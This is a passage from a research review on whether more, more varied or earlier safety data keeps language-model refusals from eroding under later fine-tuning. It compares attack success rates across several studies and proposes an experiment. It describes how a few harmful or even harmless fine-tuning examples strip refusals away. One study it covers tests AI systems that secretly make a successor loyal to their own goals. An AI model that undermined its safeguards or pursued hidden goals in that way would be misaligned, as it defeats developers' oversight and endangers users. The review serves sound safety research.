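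They usually set α to 1.25, which makes the part inside the subspace 2.25 times as large. They set k to the smallest number of directions that made the base model as safe as the aligned one, which was 6 for the Llama model with 65,600 pairs and 3 for the other models. The table gives the ASR after later training, with and without this stretching. "Obedient identity" means ten examples that teach the model to be an absolutely obedient agent.

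| Model and later training | 22,500 pairs | 22,500 pairs, stretched | 65,600 pairs | 65,600 pairs, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, mathematics | 47% | 13% | 11% | 0% |
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 69% | 56% | 32% | 9% |
| Llama-2, obedient identity | 69% | 81% | 84% | 42% |
| Mistral, mathematics | 12% | 10% | 22% | 10% |
| Mistral, Alpaca | 80% | 77% | 69% | 66% |
| Mistral, obedient identity | 48% | 16% | 37% | 3% |

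Stretching lowered the ASR in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though sometimes by only two or three points. On the Llama model with 65,600 pairs, it also cut the ASR after training on 100 harmful examples from 63% to 9%.

Adding more pairs had a less consistent effect. Without stretching, the larger set left the model safer in four of the six comparisons and less safe in the other two. The obedient-identity results also varied widely between runs, with three repeats on the same Mistral model giving ASRs of 68%, 0% and 42%.

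Stretching made the models somewhat worse assistants. The Llama model's helpfulness score fell from 2.08 to 1.79 before any fine-tuning, and it answered some harmful requests with just "No" or "None". Some of its answers were nonsense when α was 1.5. The model could still learn new tasks, and solved 36.5% of the mathematics problems after fine-tuning, compared with 37.1% without stretching. Stretching stopped helping when Perin and colleagues doubled the learning rate of the mathematics training.

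For Llama fine-tuned on mathematics, stretching the update from 22,500 pairs lowered the ASR to 13%, close to the 11% reached with almost three times as many pairs. Stretching uses no new examples, so part of the larger set's benefit may have come from moving the weights further in the same directions. A developer might get that part of the benefit by training longer on a small set. But after fine-tuning on Alpaca, stretching closed only about a third of the gap between the two sets, so the extra pairs, or the extra training on them, probably helped in some other way too.

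### The spring theory

The theory of elasticity gives a reason to expect safety training to wear off whatever the developer does. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bases the theory on the link between prediction and compression. A program can use a language model to store each token in about −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability the model gave that token. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10. Training a model to predict its data is therefore equivalent to training it to compress that data.

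A model of limited size can't compress all its training data perfectly. It saves the most space by compressing its largest dataset, the pretraining data, well. Ji and colleagues argue that when the model is then trained on new data, compression worsens most for the smaller datasets. Their theorem is that if the pretraining set is k times as large as the safety set, compression of the safety data changes about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data.

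They compare this to two springs joined end to end. Both springs feel the same force F, and the weaker one stretches more. With dataset size in place of stiffness, this gives the elastic force described earlier:

F ∝ |D| × ΔKL

Here |D| is the size of a dataset and ΔKL is the change in the model's distance from it.

Suppose the pretraining set is 100,000 times as large as the safety set, and later training moves the model 0.1 away from the safety data. The model then moves only 0.000001 away from the pretraining data. If the developer doubles the safety set and the force stays the same, the model moves 0.05 away from the safety data and still 0.000001 from the pretraining data. Doubling the safety set halves the damage to safety, but the model still moves 50,000 times as far from the safety data as from the pretraining data, down from 100,000 times.

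So on this reading, a larger safety set should last longer. But the relation fixes only the ratio between the two movements, and doubling the safety set might also change the force. The formulas in Ji and colleagues' proof suggest that it does. When the pretraining set is much the largest, they make the movement away from the safety data proportional to

amount of later data ÷ amount of pretraining data

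The movement away from the safety data does not depend on the size of the safety set. In the example, doubling the set would leave that movement at 0.1 and double the movement away from the pretraining data to 0.000002. The ratio between the two would fall to 50,000, but the model would not keep any more of its safety training.

### A higher start and a steeper fall

Ji and colleagues looked for two effects in real models. The first, resistance, is a tendency to stay close to pretrained behaviour. They saved copies of a model at three points during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. Training a model back towards its earlier behaviour gave a lower loss than training it forward in all 27 comparisons. The gaps were small for safety data, such as 0.273 against 0.281 for Llama-2-7B. Earlier copies'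 answers may also be easier to predict, which could explain the lower loss without resistance.

The second effect, rebound, is directly relevant to the size of safety sets. The researchers trained the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe answers from BeaverTails, a public collection of safe and unsafe answers. They then trained each model on 100 to 2,000 unsafe answers from the same collection. A separate model scored the safety of every response, and the researchers averaged the scores.

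The models trained on more safe data started with better scores, but after a small number of unsafe examples, their scores fell faster than the others' and ended up lower. The decline then slowed and levelled off. Ji and colleagues suggest this happens because a heavily trained model is far from its pretrained behaviour, so it returns quickly at first and slows down as it gets close.

They found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, or the reverse, so it isn't limited to safety. The pattern was stronger in larger models. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, performance fell faster at first in the larger ones and more slowly later. More pretraining had a similar effect in copies of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

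Those last two results fit the theory, but they have a simpler explanation. Larger and longer-trained models tend to learn more from each example, so they may learn more from 100 unsafe answers.

The main result fits the theory less well. Under the same force, the models with more safe data should have moved less or, by the proof's formulas, about the same amount. They moved more. Some of the steeper fall is expected, because if all the models are heading for the same low score, the one that starts highest has the furthest to fall. But that doesn't explain why the models with the most safe data finished below the others.

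The theorem also assumes that the model trains on the pretraining, safety and later data together, while the models in the experiment trained on one set after another. This difference matters in practice. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that further training on chemistry texts alone raised the ASR on direct requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, while mixing in safety examples kept it at about 2%.

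Another doubtful assumption in the proof is that the datasets are independent of one another, since unsafe answers are close to the opposite of safe ones. The proof also assumes that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge as the theory's main limitation.

The sign is also a problem. The theorem shows that a quantity called the normalised compression rate rises for both older datasets when new data arrives, and Ji and colleagues interpret this rise as worse compression. But they define the quantity as a constant minus the ordinary compression rate, so a rise should mean better compression.

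The theory is therefore best treated as an analogy, though it may still be a useful one. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* extends it to single training examples and suggests that the examples an aligned model predicts worst do the most to move it back toward its behavior before alignment. But the theorem isn't good evidence for or against larger safety sets. The rebound experiment is better evidence, at least for the case where someone trains a model directly against its safety data.

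### Longer training and more varied refusals

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* describes a similar experiment from May 2026 that varied the length of safety training instead of the size of the set. It started from base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B that had learned to follow ordinary instructions. Each model trained on a pool of 8,192 safe answers for different numbers of steps, and then on unsafe answers from BeaverTails. Safety quickly fell back to its original level however long the safety training had lasted.

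Longer training therefore gave little lasting protection against opposing data. The reported results also do not include the reversal that Ji and colleagues found, in which the models with the most safety training ended with the lowest scores.

The longer safety training still had some effect, though. When the Gemma model's measured safety had fallen back to the base model's level, it still gave the original safe answers a higher probability than the base model did. In one set of runs, the typical probability per token was 25% for the base model, 32% for the model given 128 steps of safety training and 35% for the model given 1,024 steps. Models with longer safety training also relearned safe behaviour faster. A pull towards pretraining can't by itself explain why the length of the earlier safety training still made a difference.

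The paper's theory predicts that safety will be less stable when a model's safe answers are all alike. In the simplest case, where an answer is a single token, the pull away from safe behaviour is roughly

P(safe answer) × Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the probability of each safe answer, given that the answer is safe. If the model has only one refusal, the sum is 1. If it has ten that are equally likely, the sum is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so the pull is ten times weaker. (The full formula also includes a pull in the other direction from the unsafe answers, which is small when the model nearly always refuses.)

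Researchers paired one set of harmful requests with four sets of responses. The narrowest set repeated a single refusal. The next used ten stock refusals, the third used responses written by another model, and the last used those same responses rewritten in ten styles, such as witty or poetic. Training on more varied responses made models safer to begin with. Among equally safe models, those trained on narrower responses lost their safety faster during later fine-tuning, whether on unsafe answers or on harmless Alpaca data.

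The number of requests was the same throughout, so this is good evidence that variety helps safety last, though only variety in the responses. The experimenters also tested the models on the same requests they had used for training, so it's unclear how far the benefit extends to unfamiliar ones.

### From 1,000 to 7,774 safety examples

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) followed normal practice more closely. They turned the Llama-2-7B base model into an assistant by training it on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with 0, 1,000, 5,000 or 7,774 safety examples. The safety examples were BeaverTails prompts with refusals in the style of Llama-2's chat version. They then fine-tuned the models in one of four ways. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. For the sets of 1,000 and 5,000, it uses randomly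 chosen safety examples.

| Later training | No safety examples | 1,000 | 5,000 | 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 21.7% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Alpaca instructions | 55.3% | 56.3% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| Chat summaries | 55.7% | 48.7% | 36.7% | 29.7% |
| 100 list questions | 79.0% | 77.0% | 72.7% | 69.7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 75.3% | 76.3% | 66.7% | 64.0% |

(The paper groups the list questions with harmful data because they do so much damage, but their content is innocent, such as a request for three tips for staying healthy.)

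The model trained with the full safety set of 7,774 examples was the safest after every kind of fine-tuning, but it had most of that advantage before fine-tuning began. Its harmful-answer rate was initially 18 percentage points lower than that of the model trained with 1,000 safety examples. The gap was 19 points after fine-tuning on chat summaries and 24 points after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the harmful-answer rate by 35 points for the models with 1,000 and 5,000 safety examples, and by 29 points for the model with the full set.

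Models trained on the larger safety sets kept their lead through harmless fine-tuning, but the extra data did little to slow the loss of refusals. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the lead shrank from 18 points to 12. The larger set is still clearly better for a customer, who cares about the final rate. But these results are much less encouraging about whether more data makes refusals harder to erode than those from Perin and colleagues, whose models all started from the same score.

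Hsiung and colleagues repeated the experiment on three more models, Llama-2-13B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Across all four models, those given the full safety set were safer after harmless training on Alpaca or chat summaries than those given 1,000 examples, in all eight comparisons. Harmful answers increased less with the full set in five of the eight comparisons and more in the other three. This again suggests that much of the full set's advantage came from making the models safer before the later training began.

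After harmful training, the pattern sometimes reversed, and models trained on more safety examples gave more harmful answers. Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers to 52.7% of requests when it had been trained on 1,000 safety examples, and to 89.7% when it had been trained on all 7,774. The rebound experiment found an effect in the same direction.

Training length hardly differed between the sets in this study. With three passes and batches of 32, the smallest mixture took about 5,000 updates and the largest about 5,600. But the model with the full set trained on safety examples almost eight times as often as the model with the smallest set, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more varied safety examples from the effect of more training on them.

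### When the safety data resembles the later data

Hsiung and colleagues mainly studied how the choice of safety examples, rather than their number, affects whether safety lasts. They suspected that safety training wears off faster when it resembles the later training data. To test this, they ran all the safety examples and all the later training examples through a model without safety training and recorded its internal activity at the last token of each. They used these recordings to score each safety example by its average similarity to the later data. Then they built safety sets of equal size from the most similar examples, the least similar examples or a random selection.

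Safety training usually lasted best when its examples were least similar to the later fine-tuning data. Llama-2-7B, trained on 1,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned on chat summaries, gave harmful answers in 55.0% of cases with the most similar safety set and 47.7% with the least similar. The gap was 10.3 points for Llama-2-13B with 5,000 examples and 20 points for Gemma-2-2B with 1,000.

The effect had exceptions. With 5,000 safety examples, Llama-2-7B ended up slightly less safe after harmful training if those examples were the least similar. With 1,000 examples and Alpaca training, the random set did worse than both the most and least similar sets, which a simple effect of similarity wouldn't produce. Similarity usually mattered less than the size of the safety set. For Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on chat summaries, choosing the least similar 1,000 examples instead of the most similar reduced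 the loss of safety by 7 points, while going from 1,000 random examples to the full set reduced it by 19.

Hsiung and colleagues think that when later training data resembles the safety data, both activate the same parts of the network, so the later training overwrites the weights that refusals depend on. To check this, they tracked harmful training update by update. After five updates, the harmful-answer rate had risen from about 21% to 73% with the most similar safety examples and to 70% with the least similar. The difference fits their explanation, but it also shows that using less similar safety examples does little to protect against harmful training, since nearly all the damage came within five updates in both cases.

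A developer can't use this method to choose safety examples without knowing what customers will train on. A company that hosts fine-tuning could still use it by comparing a customer's data with the safety data behind several models and starting from the model with the least overlap.

### Why the studies disagree

The kind of later training is probably the main reason. The table includes the earlier comparison by Guo and colleagues.

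| Study | Safety examples | Later training | Result with the largest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 256 and 10,000 | Harmless | Safer than with the small set |
| Perin and colleagues | 22,500 to 65,600 | Harmless | Safer in three of four comparisons |
| Hsiung and colleagues | 1,000 to 7,774 | Harmless | Safer in all eight comparisons with 1,000 |
| Hsiung and colleagues | 1,000 to 7,774 | 100 harmful examples | Safer, no different or much less safe, depending on the model |
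| Ji and colleagues | 1,000 to 10,000 | Unsafe answers | Less safe |

Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals as a side effect, and a model that prefers refusal by a wider margin can lose more of that preference before it starts complying with harmful requests. Each update on unsafe answers directly trains the model not to refuse, so even a wide margin may not last many updates.

The range of set sizes doesn't explain the disagreement, because Ji and colleagues used 1,000 to 10,000 examples, nearly the same range as Hsiung and colleagues, and reached the opposite result. Perin and colleagues used DPO, which could matter because it also makes the harmful answer in each pair less likely. But DPO alone isn't enough to make safety last, since 100 harmless examples undid the safety of the DPO model that Guo and colleagues trained.

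The similarity result may help explain why the models with the most safe data did worst in the rebound experiment. Their safe and unsafe answers both came from BeaverTails, so the two stages of training were very similar. A model trained on 10,000 safe BeaverTails answers may have become good at learning from that kind of data, including the unsafe answers. Hsiung and colleagues also used BeaverTails prompts, but they mixed them with 52,000 ordinary conversations and took their harmful examples from elsewhere.

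Differences in scoring could also play a part. Ji and colleagues averaged a safety score over all responses, so a model could end up with a lower score because its harmful answers were worse, even if it didn't give more of them. The other studies counted harmful answers.

The settings used in later fine-tuning can matter as much as the size of the safety set. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca, varying only the learning rate and batch size. The model's harmful-answer rate afterwards ranged from 15.8% to 46.4%. That spread of about 31 points is close to the 37-point difference Perin and colleagues found between their smallest and largest safety sets after Alpaca training.

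### An experiment that could settle it

No published study seems to have varied the number of different safety examples while keeping the amount of training on them fixed, and then fine-tuned the models. A fairly simple experiment could train models on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 different examples from one source, for 100, 10 and 1 passes respectively, mixed with the same ordinary data. Each model would train on 100,000 safety examples, counting repeats. Three more models, with 1,000 examples for 1 or 10 passes and 10,000 examples for 1 pass, would show the effect of longer training on the same data.

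All the models should start from the same safety score, or the result could again mostly reflect differences in their starting scores. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* does this by comparing copies saved when their scores match. The starting test should include hard requests as well as direct ones.

Each model would then be fine-tuned on at least two kinds of harmless data, and separately on unsafe answers, with the same settings for every model. Testing after 5, 25, 100 and 1,000 updates would show how fast safety falls and where it ends up. The experimenters should also check for over-refusal and measure how well each model learned its new task, since a model that learned nothing could seem to have durable safety.

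The test needs many more than 100 requests, because reliably telling an ASR of 15% from one of 20% takes about 900 requests per model. The test also needs repeated runs, because fine-tuning can add a lot of noise. When Guan and colleagues repeated some of their safety training with three random seeds, the ASR typically varied by about half a percentage point, but it varied by as much as 68 points in the obedient-identity runs by Perin and colleagues.

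If the model with 100,000 different examples kept its refusals longest after the same amount of safety training, variety would be the cause, and collecting more data would be worthwhile. If all three models lost safety at the same rate, but models trained for fewer passes lost it faster, a developer could get the same durability by training longer on a small set. If the models differed after harmless training but all lost their refusals equally quickly when trained on unsafe answers, larger safety sets would help ordinary customers but wouldn't stop anyone trying to remove the refusals.

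## Safety data in pretraining

The larger safety sets compared so far were all used to train models that had finished pretraining. Some researchers now include safety material in pretraining. Their models often lose less safety in later fine-tuning, but these models were also trained on far more safety text than any fine-tuning set contains. The gain could come from adding safety text earlier, using more of it, or both.

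### What goes into the corpus

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a web corpus to train SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights. They used classifiers to score each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and handled it according to its score.

Documents that scored 0 stayed as they were. For those that scored 1 to 3, a Llama model with 8 billion weights wrote new versions that kept the facts and added context. One original web page, about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, contained little besides a caption and an invitation to sign in. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynchings were and how racism led to them. The new versions came in 12 formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures, and totaled more than 100 billion tokens.

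The Llama model turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses, gives a reason and sometimes suggests an alternative. It also turned these dialogues into educational articles about the ethics of the same subjects. Maini and colleagues call these articles moral education.

Finally, they scattered a warning tag through unsafe passages, so that the model learned to predict the tag near harmful text. As the model writes, a search procedure called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations, checks how likely each is to produce the tag next, and discards the half most likely to do so.

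Every model then went through the same assistant training, which included two public safety datasets, and had a low attack success rate (ASR) afterwards. Differences between the models appeared after one more round of fine-tuning, on school mathematics.

| Pretraining text | ASR after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
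| Refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| Moral education added as well | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added as well, with SafeBeam | about 8% |

Keeping only the safest text made the final model less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never read unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. A five-point rise could be partly noise, since pretraining is too expensive to repeat many times, but the fall from 43.8% to 20.0% is much harder to explain that way. The last row is less comparable with the others because SafeBeam changes how the model writes as well as what it has read.

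Adding the tags only during assistant training gave an attack success rate of about 30% after mathematics fine-tuning, nearly four times as high as with tags in pretraining.

These results don't isolate the effect of timing, because SafeLM's safety material differs from an ordinary model's in amount and kind as well as timing. The two public datasets used in assistant training have about 350,000 items in total. At a generous 300 tokens each, that is about 100 million tokens, a thousandth of the rewritten web text. Most of the rewritten text also contains no request to refuse, so it doesn't consist of safety examples in the usual sense.

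### When to start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, kept the same kinds of safety material but varied when they introduced it. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens each, adding the safety material from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until it was added, each model trained only on text that the classifiers had scored as safe.

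| Stage tested | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After assistant training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | about 20% | 0% |

Among the base models, the one trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe under ordinary sampling, which supports the surprising step in the earlier ablation. The best starting point after mathematics fine-tuning is slightly unclear, because the paper's results section gives 20%, a caption lists 0% and 20% as equally good, and the abstract gives a range of 20% to 60%.

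Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn ordinary language and facts before it can learn from safety data. They think an early start helps SafeBeam because the model has longer to learn which text goes with the warning tag. Probes of the models' activations fit the second idea, since earlier starts made safe and harmful text easier to tell apart. But the models that separated the two most clearly weren't the safest under ordinary sampling. After harmless fine-tuning, too, how well a model recognised harm didn't match how safely it behaved.

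A later start also means less safety data. Three models trained on the mixture that included it for 600, 480 and 240 billion tokens. The first wasn't the safest under ordinary sampling, so more safety data isn't always better, even at this scale.

The experiment still can't show that the effects of early safety data last, because it varied only when the data started, and every model that received any kept receiving it until pretraining ended. A better test would be to train a model on safety data only in the first fifth of pretraining, and that model might do badly.

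### The same data, seen earlier

The cleanest experiment on timing doesn't involve safety. In May 2026, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, trained small models in three stages:

1. pretraining on about 10 billion tokens of general web text;
2. post-training on a much smaller set that teaches a particular skill;
3. fine-tuning on 200 million tokens of something else.

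The skill in the second stage was either music or following instructions, and the third stage used chemistry, instructions or music. The main models had 135 million weights, and a second series had 1 billion. Feng and colleagues measured loss on held-out text and did not test the models' behaviour.

They varied the mixing fraction λ, the share of the post-training set that is also included in pretraining. At λ = 0, the normal practice, pretraining includes none of the set, and at λ = 1 it includes the whole set once. They tried five values of λ with music sets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens, so the music made up at most about 3% of pretraining.

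In the first experiment, post-training on music continued until it stopped helping, and the loss on music was then almost the same at every λ. But after fine-tuning on chemistry, the models with a higher λ retained more of their performance on music. A developer who tested the models only at the end of post-training would have seen almost no benefit from early exposure.

The high-λ models had an advantage in this comparison because they trained on some or all of the music set one more time. The second experiment removed that advantage by training every model on each music token exactly once, with a share λ of the tokens in pretraining and the rest in post-training. With a set of 150 million tokens and λ = 0.25, for example, a model trained on 37.5 million music tokens in pretraining and 112.5 million in post-training.

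With the total amount of music data fixed, moving some of it into pretraining lowered the model's score before chemistry training, because less was left for post-training, but raised its score afterward. Initial performance was best when all the music was saved for post-training, while the best retention required including some in pretraining. Feng and colleagues place the best split between the two extremes, but they also report that retention kept improving as λ rose, so it isn't clear where the best split lies.

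The advantage held across different training settings, in all four combinations of skill and later material. The 1-billion-weight models showed a similar pattern. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, improved retention further when used in post-training.

The explanation uses a simplified network in which the strength of each feature is the product of two weights, a × b. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so if both are zero, neither can grow. Training on general web text doesn't push the network to build features used only for music, so post-training on music has to adapt features that other subjects also use. Training on chemistry then overwrites them. Including a little music in pretraining builds dedicated features early, and post-training strengthens them. Later training on chemistry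 doesn't change these features because chemistry text doesn't activate them.

If refusals work the same way, early safety examples should build features that respond only to harmful requests, and harmless fine-tuning should leave those features mostly unchanged. Harmful fine-tuning would activate them, so the protection should be much weaker against it. This is only a prediction, because the data were music, chemistry and instructions, not safety, and a refusal involves a choice that predicting music doesn't.

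The smallest early dose in these experiments was 7.5 million tokens, or 0.075% of pretraining. In Olmo 3's pretraining text, 10,000 safety examples would be a far smaller share, perhaps too small to have any effect. Midtraining looks more practical. Olmo 3's midtraining uses 100 billion tokens, so about 250,000 examples of 300 tokens each would reach 0.075%.

### Text about how AI systems behave

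Pretraining data also includes text about AI systems, from safety research to science fiction. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether this text affects how a model behaves. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a tempting choice and behave either well or badly.

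The test gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

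| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text helped, but adding examples of well-behaved AI helped much more. All the models then went through identical supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO), with about 150,000 safety examples in SFT and 26,000 safety pairs in DPO. When Tice and colleagues also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with the added examples.

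The effect of pretraining persisted through a large amount of safety training, but that training mostly covered dangerous or toxic requests, while the test covered deception and the pursuit of power. A fairer comparison would teach the same things in both stages. The effect of pretraining can also reverse. After post-training, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the ordinary model.

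The most useful result for separating the effects of timing and quantity comes from models trained on the good examples late. One version was trained on 500 million tokens of them in a short extra stage after midtraining. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the version trained on 5.5 billion tokens spread throughout. Late training on an eleventh of the material had nearly the same effect. Each version was trained only once, so the two-point gap may be due to chance.

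This does not fit well with a simple rule that earlier is better. However, Feng and colleagues compared pretraining with post-training, and both of these models were trained on the documents before post-training began. Perhaps it is enough to include the documents while the model is still training on general text.

Tice and colleagues also report that the effect survived harmless fine-tuning but did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely.

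### Safety verdicts in the text

Making the pretraining text safe may not be enough, because a model can infer harmful things from harmless ones. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) showed this in an artificial world of invented medical facts. A statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure" counted as harmless, since patients need to know about side effects, but telling someone which drug would cause heart failure counted as harmful. Even with every harmful statement removed from pretraining, the model could still work out which drug caused a given outcome, and after harmless fine-tuning it answered 43.2% of the harmful requests. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome prevented this, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

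Their alternative, published in June 2026, trains the model to check its own output. They split ordinary web text into passages of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to label each one, adding either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category after the passage. The text ends after an unsafe label. A model pretrained on this text learns to label its own answers as it writes them and to stop after an unsafe label. They trained a 1.7-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens of this text and used the same format in supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

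The model's attack success rate stayed near zero after fine-tuning on mathematics. It was still low after fine-tuning on harmful examples, while the rates for SafeLM and a model with ordinary pretraining both rose above 75%.

Two other measures helped keep the reflection model safe, however. For every model in the comparison, the team mixed about 30 examples from its original SFT data into the later training data, a method called replay. They also changed the prompt format so that the reflection model began each answer with a verdict. A company that hosts its own model can use both measures, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave both out. The habit learned in pretraining did not last without them, and the reflection model's ASR rose from 0% to 20.75% after training on mathematics and from 7.0% to 79.5% after harmful training.

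Including verdicts in pretraining seemed to make the habit of writing them last longer. Li and colleagues trained another model with verdicts only in post-training. With the replay and the changed format, both models kept writing verdicts after harmless training. Under harmful training, the model without verdicts in pretraining soon stopped writing them, while the other continued for longer. The model with verdicts in pretraining also caught 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for the other.

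With a verdict at least every 100 words or so, 100 billion tokens contain several hundred million verdicts, again far more than any post-training set could supply. The experiment shows that including verdicts in pretraining as well as afterwards helps, but it doesn't show whether fewer would have been enough.

### Passing pretrained safety to another model

An experiment from October 2026 suggests that a model that didn't learn safety during pretraining can partly catch up later, which it shouldn't be able to do if safety has to be there during pretraining to last. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SafeLM as a teacher for SmolLM2, a model of the same size and design with ordinary pretraining.

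SmolLM2 learned from SafeLM by distillation, in which one model learns to match another's predictions. SmolLM2 wrote its own responses to prompts from SafeLM's safety corpus. At each position in a response, the training compared the two models' probabilities for the next token and moved SmolLM2's closer to SafeLM's. SmolLM2 also trained on ordinary assistant data and the usual public safety sets, so that it stayed useful. The table gives the average ASR on four tests, before and after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

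| Model and safety training | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, safety in pretraining | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| SmolLM2, ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| SmolLM2, learning from SafeLM's responses | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| SmolLM2, corrected by SafeLM on its own responses | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The last two rows make the most informative comparison. Both students had the same teacher and the same source of prompts, and they were almost equally safe at first, but only the one that trained on its own responses kept most of its safety. A student that trains on SafeLM's responses learns from text it might never write, while one that trains on its own responses is corrected on the mistakes it tends to make. Lee and colleagues similarly found that reasoning models became safer by training on text they had written themselves.

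The right kind of training after pretraining can therefore give a model much of this durability, though here it didn't give all of it. When Shang and colleagues replaced 10% of the mathematics data with harmful examples, the distilled model had an ASR of 51.0% on a different test, compared with 57.4% for the model with ordinary safety training. At 20% harmful data, the distilled model no longer had an advantage over that model, while SafeLM's ASR was still only 23.2%.

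The method worked less well on larger models from another family. After mathematics fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-3B had an ASR of 11.6% with distillation and 18.7% with ordinary safety training. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 11.9% and 16.7%.

SafeLM did poorly on four tests of general ability, averaging 27.4%, while the distilled SmolLM2 averaged 48.2%. The comparison isn't fair, because SmolLM2's developers pretrained it on about 11 trillion tokens, many times more than SafeLM's developers used. Shang and colleagues suggest that safety pretraining may have lowered SafeLM's scores, but Maini and colleagues found little difference in ability between SafeLM and a model they had trained in the same way on raw text.

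The same difference in pretraining makes the safety results harder to interpret. SmolLM2 with ordinary safety training reached an ASR of 14.2% after training on mathematics, while Maini and colleagues' raw-text model reached 38.8% on the same four collections of requests. Different settings may explain the gap, or longer ordinary pretraining may also help safety training last.

### Removing knowledge instead of adding refusals

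The effect of filtering depends on what the filter removes. Filtering made models less safe in two of these studies, but it also produced some of the strongest resistance to harmful fine-tuning on record.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make models that don't know certain biology facts that could help someone build a weapon. They searched the pretraining text for specialised terms and removed documents that contained at least two, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, they used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the last stage of pretraining and restored the harmless ones. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. These models scored about as well on general knowledge as a model trained on unfiltered text, and much worse on that biology.

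The team tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on relevant scientific papers. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, whereas earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia text didn't restore any of the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid a leading method that suppresses knowledge after pretraining.

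O'Brien and colleagues explain the contrast with refusals by separating knowledge from propensities, tendencies such as being rude or complying with harmful requests. Complying takes no special facts, so a model can pick up the tendency from almost any text, and a few examples can bring it back. But precise technical knowledge comes from a small number of documents, and someone has to teach the subject to a model that was trained without them. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned several of the models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered ones weren't consistently harder to corrupt.

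In terms of task complexity, a short program can make a model stop refusing, but a program that supplies biology knowledge the model lacks has to be long enough to contain that knowledge.

Filtering also has limits. When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models used it well, so a model that can search the web may be able to look up what filtering removed. No defence the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. The team also points out that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much for a determined person with the right equipment. Good training data may be harder to get, since the collection of papers and test questions the team used cost its makers over $200,000.

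Filtering can't replace safety examples for most requests, because a model needs to know about poisons to advise a worried parent and about fraud to warn a pensioner.

### Cost and scale

Pretraining experiments are expensive, so most of these results come from a single run per condition. Each full run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. The pretraining for *Deep Ignorance* cost $476,000 in total, although filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

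Adding safety data late takes far less compute. Tice and colleagues added a stage of 1 billion tokens after midtraining, half of it synthetic documents and half repeated midtraining text. At the same compute per token, that comes to about 36 chip-hours, and a developer can apply the stage to an existing base model. The model lost about two points of average performance on seven general tests, compared with four points when the documents ran throughout pretraining.

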